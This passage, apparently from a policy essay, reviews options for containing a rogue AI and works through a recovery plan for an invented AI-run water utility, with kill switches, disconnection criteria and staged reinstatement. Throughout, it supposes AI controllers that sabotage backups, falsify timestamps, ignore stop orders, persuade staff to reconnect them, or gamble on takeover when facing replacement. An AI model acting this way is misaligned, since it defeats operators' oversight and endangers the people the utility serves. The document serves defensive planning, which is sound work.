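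This argument relies heavily on the word "eventually". If the chance of a trigger is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 10%. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%, however long society waits. The conclusion therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than AI systems gain access, which the argument cannot show. Stix and colleagues give a reason for pessimism, which is that commercial pressure will lead people to grant AI more permissions over time.

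The playbook's advice is sound even if its conclusion is too strong. It recommends limiting where organisations use an AI, what the AI can reach and what it may do, and reassessing the risk whenever any of these changes. For a waterworks, that means repeating the containment tests after each model update or new connection. The playbook also calls for "easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but leaves their contents to others, so it is more useful for preventing an incident than for recovering from one.

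### Would a drastic shutdown do more harm than the AI?

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the extreme case of an AI that has spread worldwide and threatens human survival or the US government. Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take quickly, on its own and with global effect, and examined three:

- Nuclear explosions in space would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer's rough example needs about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would shield many computers, other nuclear powers might retaliate, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI.
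- Shutting down the internet would hinder copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. But the internet has many alternative routes and no central switch, and a capable AI might work around the disruption. People would also have to organise the rest of the response without the internet.
- Specialised defensive AI might compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. No such tool exists, and people might lose control of it too.

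Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't be reliable, that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential. The reasoning is persuasive because each option depends on several assumptions. The nuclear option would work only if the pulses did enough damage, enough weapons were available, the attack harmed the AI more than people, and nobody retaliated. If each of these four assumptions had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would hold only one time in 16.

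This pessimism does not extend to a single plant. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, but suggests that they would often be better when officials can identify specific targets. The operators of a waterworks can do this because they know where its pumps are.

Gruetzemacher accepts that a Class 2 shutdown could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, and would reserve it for cases where human disempowerment is imminent. To make shutdowns less harmful, Gruetzemacher proposes preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power in advance. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more broadly for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

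Preparation also lets people act on weaker evidence, because disconnecting an AI is justified at a lower probability of harm when it costs less. If an AI could cause $20 million of damage, a backup that cuts the cost of disconnecting it from $10 million to $200,000 lowers the required probability from 50% to 1%. For a local operator, this is the most useful result of the debate, because the evidence will be weakest when disconnection would do the most good.

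### Is recovery possible against a far more capable AI?

Some writers believe that people could not recover from a superintelligent adversary, a view associated with Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, a sufficiently capable AI would anticipate every countermeasure, so planning for recovery largely distracts from prevention.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would be limited by computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher builds on this idea and argues that defenders don't need to outsmart the AI if they can make it depend on something that intelligence alone can't provide. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment that people control, and power stations could have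 physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post responding to the RAND work, points out that infrastructure able to withstand a hostile superintelligence would also withstand one that obeyed a criminal or a rogue state. Solving alignment would not protect against the second case. This is a good reason to attempt hardening, but it also shows how demanding the task is.

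The usual reply is that the AI would target the people instead of the mathematics. Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would remain possible and aims to leave the AI with only such uncertain methods. If ten employees can each reconnect an AI controller, and it has a 5% chance of persuading any one of them, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If reconnection requires two of them to use physical keys, the chance that at least two give in is about 9%. The real improvement could be smaller, because a story that convinces one employee may well convince another.

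Both sides may be right about different cases. Physical limits and backup controllers can protect a waterworks far better than they can stop an AI that has money, human helpers and copies in many countries. Physical safeguards are well worth having, but nobody has tested either position against a superintelligence, so an operator should not treat the safeguards as proof that recovery will succeed.

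### Can people trust defensive AI?

An AI that hunts another AI would need to be capable enough to win and controllable enough to be safe. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, since restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it lose. But the hunter could have whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power, and that advantage might make up for the restrictions.

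Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for removing an AI after containment than for containing it, because they don't immediately cut off the power and networks the AI needs. Containing the AI first is also safer, because a hunter working inside a network that people have already isolated can do less damage if it makes a mistake or betrays them.

A utility has little reason to let an AI hunt for threats inside its control system. It can get much of the benefit by having an AI read copies of the logs on an isolated machine, as Hugging Face did, and letting people carry out its recommendations. The AI could still mislead them, but it couldn't operate equipment itself.

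### Does resilience deter?

Gruetzemacher argues that good preparation could discourage an AI from trying to take control, because it would see less chance of success. The threat of a shutdown has to be credible, and officials are more likely to carry out one that society can survive.

Whether lowering an AI's chance of success deters it from attempting a takeover depends on what it expects if it does nothing. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and keeping its present position at w. It gains by trying whenever its chance of success, p, is greater than w. If w is 0.1, cutting p from 0.3 to 0.05 deters it. But if it learns that its operator will replace it next week, w might fall to 0.01, and a 0.05 chance is then worth taking. Gruetzemacher similarly notes that systems expecting replacement may take significant risks.

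*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, another forum post, suggests that an early misaligned AI might rationally flee instead of building a more powerful successor whose aims it couldn't guarantee. Such an AI would weigh its options, as deterrence requires, but blocking one might only make it choose another. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents or stop a backdoor that responds to a trigger without weighing the consequences.

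There is no direct evidence on whether deterrence works, so operators should treat it as a possible extra benefit. The calculation is still reason enough to keep replacement plans out of any email, calendar or document store the AI can read, and to remove the AI's authority before announcing the change, since both steps are easy.

### A tabletop exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency" that covered part of this problem. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants with government experience played senior officials advising the US president.

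| | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Exercise 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Exercise 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Exercise 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

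The participants' decisions depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for military conflict, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to stop it spreading. Because they could not do both, some proposed actions that would make sense whatever the cause: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

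All four groups wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could shut them down. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the equipment. They all wanted backups for critical infrastructure. One group realised that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another way to talk to companies and other governments. The participants recognised that they needed a detailed plan and thought the United States didn't have one.

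These findings are useful mainly as a list of what informed people notice they lack. The exercise did not test whether any shutdown or backup would work, and had no measure of success. Two-thirds of the participants were analysts, many of them familiar with AI policy, so a typical group of officials might have taken longer to consider a rogue AI. The organisers also announced the true cause after a week, which a real adversary would try to hide. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants may have better tools for identifying an attacker or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four would give stronger evidence.

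A water utility could adapt the exercise in an afternoon. The organiser would give three small groups the same description of pumps behaving strangely, but tell one that a hacker was responsible, another that the supplier had delivered a tampered model, and the third that the AI had aims of its own. Each group would list what it would do in the first hour. Any differences between the lists would show where the plan depends on a diagnosis that staff won't have.

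## A worked recovery plan for an AI-run water utility

This plan is for an invented water utility that serves 200,000 people from 12 pumping stations. An AI agent sets the pump schedules and valve positions, sorts alarms and maintains the backup scripts. The utility's numbers are illustrative, and a real operator would have to substitute its own.

Some American towns recently had to carry out part of such a plan, running their water systems by hand at a few hours' notice. In late July 2026, intruders attacked internet-connected equipment at water utilities in at least seven states. The suspects are outsiders, possibly Iranian, rather than an AI controller. The FBI and Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the intruders changed the addresses and passwords of programmable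 logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, and the damage depended partly on whether they could switch to manual operation.

### Preparing the plant

The engineers first list the trusted base, leaving out everything the agent can change. That rules out most of what staff use every day:

| What staff need | Normal source, which the agent can alter | Replacement |
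|---|---|---|
| Water levels and pressures | Control-room screens | Glass tank gauges and mechanical pressure gauges |
| Warnings | The agent's sorted alarm list | Separate floats that ring a bell |
| Pump control | Schedules stored in the PLCs | Hand switches and float switches |
| PLC programs | Nightly backups | Read-only discs that engineers write themselves |
| Instructions and phone numbers | Shared drive and email | Paper copies at every station |

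The base also includes radios, a laptop that has never joined the network, and the keys to each station. For the phone list, the utility can fill in and print the contacts page of EPA's *Incident Action Checklist* (2024), which has spaces for the local laboratory, the health department, and the FBI.

The backup scripts are the worst weakness. An agent that maintains them could leave a vital file out of the backups for months while every backup appeared to succeed. The engineers move the backup job to a separate server, which collects the copies through an account the agent can't use. The agent may suggest changes to a script, but a person has to install them.

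The shut-off uses a transmitter in the control room that sends a coded permit signal to a relay at each station. When someone turns the transmitter off, all 12 relays open, which disconnects the pumps from the PLCs and puts them under the control of float switches. Motorised valves lose power and stay where they are until a crew turns them by hand. The transmitter has its own power supply and no network connection, so the agent can't keep the signal going.

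The minimum safe service for this utility is 16 million gallons a day, which eight of the 12 stations can deliver. FEMA's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023), in which the US disaster agency puts prices on lost services, assumes normal household use of 160 gallons per person a day and a basic need of 6.6 gallons for drinking and sanitation. For this utility, those rates come to 32 million and 1.3 million gallons a day. The lower amount might be enough for people filling containers from tankers, but it can't keep a pipe network under pressure, and the FBI and EPA warn that low pressure may let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Indoor use alone is about 59 gallons per person a day, which accounts for 12 million gallons of the minimum. The other 4 million is an allowance for hospitals, firefighting and leaks.

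### Who may disconnect the agent

The shift supervisor may disconnect the agent at any hour without asking anyone. Running the whole system by hand costs far more, so the operations manager or a named deputy decides whether to do it. Reconnecting the agent takes two physical keys. The operations manager has one and the chief engineer has the other.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for each isolation step in advance. At this utility, any of the following is enough to disconnect the agent:

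- A local gauge and the screen disagree by more than a set amount, and a second reading confirms it.
- The agent tries to change its own permissions, the backups or a safety limit.
- The agent ignores a stop order or works around it.
- The developer or a government agency warns that the same model is compromised elsewhere.

If a gauge disagrees with the screen, the supervisor has 30 minutes to find an innocent explanation, a limit similar to the one OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face intrusion. The other three signs on the list require immediate disconnection. The supervisor may also act on a suspicion the list doesn't cover. The utility keeps the list only on paper, because an agent that could read it would know what to avoid.

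### From disconnection to rebuilding

The supervisor works from one printed page:

| Step | What it guards against | Go on when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut the agent's authority | New commands and ones already queued | The permit signal is off and the agent's server has no network link |
| 2. Read the local gauges | False displays | Someone has read every tower and station in person |
| 3. Run the pumps by hand | Altered PLC programs and safety settings | Towers hold their level for a full four-hour round and chlorine tests pass |
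| 4. Preserve the evidence | Deleted or edited logs | Two matching copies exist, one of them off site |
| 5. Replace credentials | Return through copied keys or new accounts | Old credentials fail and every account has a named owner |
| 6. Rebuild from a known-good state | Changes hidden in programs or backups | Every program matches its read-only copy and a second engineer has signed |
| 7. Reconnect in stages | Dormant changes and forgotten connections | Gauges and screens agree for three days at each group of stations |

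Cutting the agent's authority must also stop its pending tasks (Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, 2026). A valve movement scheduled for 3 a.m. may already be stored in a PLC. Opening the relay cuts power to the valve, so it can't move even if the PLC issues the command. Staff also unplug the supplier's remote link and the stations' cellular modems. They leave the agent's server on because the EPA advises against turning off or rebooting a compromised computer before investigators have examined it.

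Crews then drive out to read the gauges. They visit every station, even those whose readings look normal on screen, because the readings may be wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported an official warning that Iranian hackers had altered PLC programs so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting the operators. In Plymouth, Minnesota, crews visited the sites after the city lost contact with two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, according to MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026) and CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026).

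Three teams need four hours to visit 12 stations at an hour each. When full, the utility's towers hold 8 million gallons, which lasts six hours at normal demand and 12 hours at minimum demand. A hostile controller may have let the levels fall before anyone noticed, so the crews check the towers first, and the utility immediately asks customers to stop watering their gardens. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that officials in Braham, Minnesota, made a similar appeal to the town's roughly 1,700 residents when their pump stopped.

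If only one gauge doesn't match its screen and nothing else looks wrong, the pumps stay on their float switches while an engineer examines the sensor. If gauges at two or more stations don't match their screens, or the agent has tried to exceed its authority, the operations manager orders manual control. Before starting a pump, the crew tests its pressure relief valve and overload cut-out.

ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) describes how workers at Braham isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Restoring a backup that quickly may be unwise if the adversary is an agent that has been maintaining the backups. The invented utility gets its water flowing by hand and spends days checking the backups.

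A separate team preserves the evidence so that the pump crews don't have to. They copy the server's memory and disks and record which accounts were logged in and which programs were running. Staff can wait until this is done to cancel most credentials because the network is disconnected. But they cancel any credentials that work from outside the network, such as the supplier's login or a cloud storage key, in the first hour.

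The July intruders locked operators out of their PLCs by changing the passwords. The utility therefore stores a spare PLC of each type and a paper list of addresses, so a crew can replace a unit it can't log in to.

The engineers rebuild from their read-only discs, choosing a disc by weighing the risk that it is contaminated against the work they would lose by restoring it. The EPA suggests checking a backup's time stamp to find out whether the incident compromised it, but a time stamp is poor evidence here because an agent that writes the backup scripts can also write the dates.

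One organisation in the July attacks found altered programs because the logic differed across several of its sites. An agent in charge of all 12 stations could make the same change at every one, so the engineers compare each program with the disc as well as with the programs at other stations. After these checks, they turn the PLC's key switch to "run", which blocks further changes. Turning it earlier would lock in whatever program the agent had left.

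Engineers first restore the ordinary control software without the agent. They reconnect three stations at a time and wait three days before the next group, so the whole job takes 12 days. Meanwhile, automatic tests repeatedly try to reach the isolated network from outside and alert staff if one gets through, as CI Fortify recommends. The City of Plymouth moved faster, restoring its links about a day and a half after losing them and monitoring the system overnight. Crews were still making manual checks a week after the attack.

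### Staffing three weeks of manual operation

If preserving evidence, replacing credentials and rebuilding take ten days, crews will be visiting stations for about three weeks. Each of the 12 stations needs a visit every four hours, and each visit takes one team-hour, including the drive. That makes 12 team-hours of work every four hours, which requires three teams per shift, or nine teams across three shifts.

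With eight teams, the utility has 64 team-hours a day, and the average interval rises to 4.5 hours. But if the night shift has only two teams, its rounds take six hours, when few customers are awake to report a dry tap. The utility could instead keep the four-hour interval by shutting four stations whenever only two teams are on duty.

Running nine teams a day requires 63 team-shifts a week. Each team works five shifts a week, and leave, sickness and training might take 15% of those, so the utility needs 63/(5 × 0.85), or about 15 teams.

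| Stations running | Teams per shift | Teams per day | Teams on the staff | People, at two per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose the utility has 20 trained people, enough to maintain the minimum service for as long as necessary but not the normal one. For the first few days, 12-hour shifts would let six teams a day cover all 12 stations, but three weeks of that would exhaust the staff. Both rows of the table leave no time for meals or stuck valves, so the plan needs at least one spare team on the day shift. The workload falls as stations reconnect. Once six have reconnected and need only one visit per shift, seven teams a day are enough.

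Small utilities have far less capacity to operate manually. Braham's public works department has two people. A week after the attack, they were still running the plant by hand and had to be inside it to change anything, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

Neighbouring utilities can lend crews, but they may need help at the same time, as more than 30 Minnesota communities did. The FBI and EPA point out that utilities whose networks came from the same contractor may share a weakness. At least one partner in a mutual-aid agreement should therefore use different equipment and a different AI model.

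The treatment works has a tighter deadline. eCFR's *Filtration sampling requirements*, part of the US drinking-water rules, requires a utility whose continuous cloudiness monitors fail to take samples by hand every four hours, and allows this for no more than five working days. A utility that no longer trusts those monitors would be wise to plan around the same limit by keeping spare meters with their own displays.

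### A false alarm on a Sunday night

At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, an operator on a routine round reads 2.9 m on the glass gauge of one tower. The screen shows 3.4 m. A second gauge reading matches the first, and nobody can explain the difference from the screen within 30 minutes, so the supervisor turns off the permit signal. The float switches take over, and two extra teams spend the night reading gauges. All the other gauges match their screen readings. In the morning, an engineer finds a blocked pipe leading to the level sensor, then compares the station's PLC program with the read-only copy and finds no change.

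That night costs about $3,000 in overtime for four people and some wasted electricity. Going straight to full manual operation for three days would have cost about $30,000 in labor, with eighteen people working eight hours a day at $70 an hour. Extra electricity and an outside specialist might have raised the total to $50,000.

The utility has to weigh this against the cost of delay. FEMA values a complete loss of water service at $138 per person per day, in 2022 dollars. Suppose waiting until Monday would give a hostile controller time to cut off a quarter of the customers for a day. The loss would be 50,000 × $138, or $6.9 million. If an unneeded response costs C and delay in a real attack costs L, responding is cheaper on average when the chance of a hostile controller is above C/(C + L).

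| Response | Cost if unneeded | Worthwhile when the chance of a hostile controller exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One night on float switches, with gauge readings | $3,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Three days of full manual operation | $50,000 | 1 in 140 |

A single unexplained reading probably falls between the two. If a hostile controller would appear once in 1,000 years of operation, and faulty sensors produce one unexplained reading a year, the chance that any given reading comes from a hostile controller is about 1 in 1,000. That justifies the night on float switches but not the three days. If a gauge at another station had also disagreed, and this was 20 times as likely with a hostile controller as without one, the chance would rise to about 1 in 50, and the manager should order manual control.

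The same calculation shows that sensor maintenance is part of security. If neglected sensors produced ten unexplained readings a year, each would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of indicating a hostile controller, which is too low to justify even the cheap response.

FEMA's figure is an average for comparing disaster projects, and the first hours of a real shortage may cost much less. If delay cost a tenth as much, the threshold for the cheap response would rise to about 1 in 230, and the supervisor should look for more evidence before acting. A town like Braham is closer to that case because its tower usually holds two days of water. Crews can also make mistakes during manual operation. If there is a 0.5% chance that one causes the same $6.9 million outage, the threshold for three days of manual operation rises to about 1 in 80.

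### Returning the agent to service, or not

After a real compromise, the same model may return only if investigators have traced the trouble to a hijacking and closed the route. If they suspect the model itself, or can't tell, the utility qualifies a substitute with an empty memory. Either one starts at the bottom:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Shortest stay | Conditions for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
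| No access | Nothing at the plant; engineers test it on recorded data | Until the rebuild is complete | Forbidden commands from its account fail at every station |
| Advice only | Read a one-way copy of the plant's data and propose schedules | 3 months | Staff can explain every proposal they accepted, and the agent has not tried to exceed its access |
| Limited authority | Set pump times at two stations during the day shift | 6 months | Engineers can explain every time a float switch had to override it, and the crews have passed a manual drill |
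| Full authority | Set pump schedules and valve positions at all 12 stations, within hard-wired limits | Yearly review | – |

After any unexplained breach, the agent loses all access again. Even with full authority, it never regains access to the backup scripts, and the separate alarm bell stays in place.

Nine months of good behaviour wouldn't rule out a backdoor. The stages mainly limit the damage while staff find out whether the barriers work. They also follow the Australian Signals Directorate's general advice, reported in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. However, the directorate would limit agents to low-risk work, and moving valves for 200,000 people hardly counts as that. An operator who applied the limit strictly would stop at the advice-only stage.

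Cost may also favor keeping the agent at advice only. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) recommends comparing the work of people alone, AI alone and both together, and the advice-only stage is a good time to do this. Suppose the agent saves $240,000 of electricity a year with full authority and $190,000 when staff carry out its proposals. Full authority would then be worth only $50,000 a year more. One needless three-day spell of manual operation would cancel that gain, as would an added 0.7% yearly chance of the $6.9 million outage. This utility would do better to leave the agent at advice only permanently, unless staff can't keep up with its proposals. Staff would still have to judge those proposals, because a hostile agent could try to cause damage through the people who follow its advice.

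If the managers decide never to return the model to service, they still have to retire it properly. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that failing to decommission an agent promptly can leave its access in place and lead to unintended activity. Staff cancel the model's accounts, scheduled tasks and supplier connection, and keep one encrypted copy of the model as evidence.

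### A year of drills

The utility spreads its unannounced drills over the year and saves the longest for October, when demand is lower.

| When | Drill | Target |
|---|---|---|
| January | Turn off the permit signal at all 12 stations | Float switches take over everywhere, and a queued command moves nothing |
| Every quarter | Diagnose a fault from conflicting readings | Each crew identifies the false reading and chooses the right next step |
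| April | Load a PLC program from a read-only disc onto a spare unit | The spare runs a pump, and its program matches the disc |
| June | Call in crews at night by radio, using the paper list | Six teams are ready to start within 12 hours |
| September | Replace every credential on one station's equipment | The old ones fail, and the crew can still log in |
| October | Run eight stations by hand for 24 hours, through three shifts | 16 million gallons delivered at safe pressure, with no missed visits or chlorine tests |

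If the staff miss a target, the agent gains no further authority until they have repeated the drill and met it.
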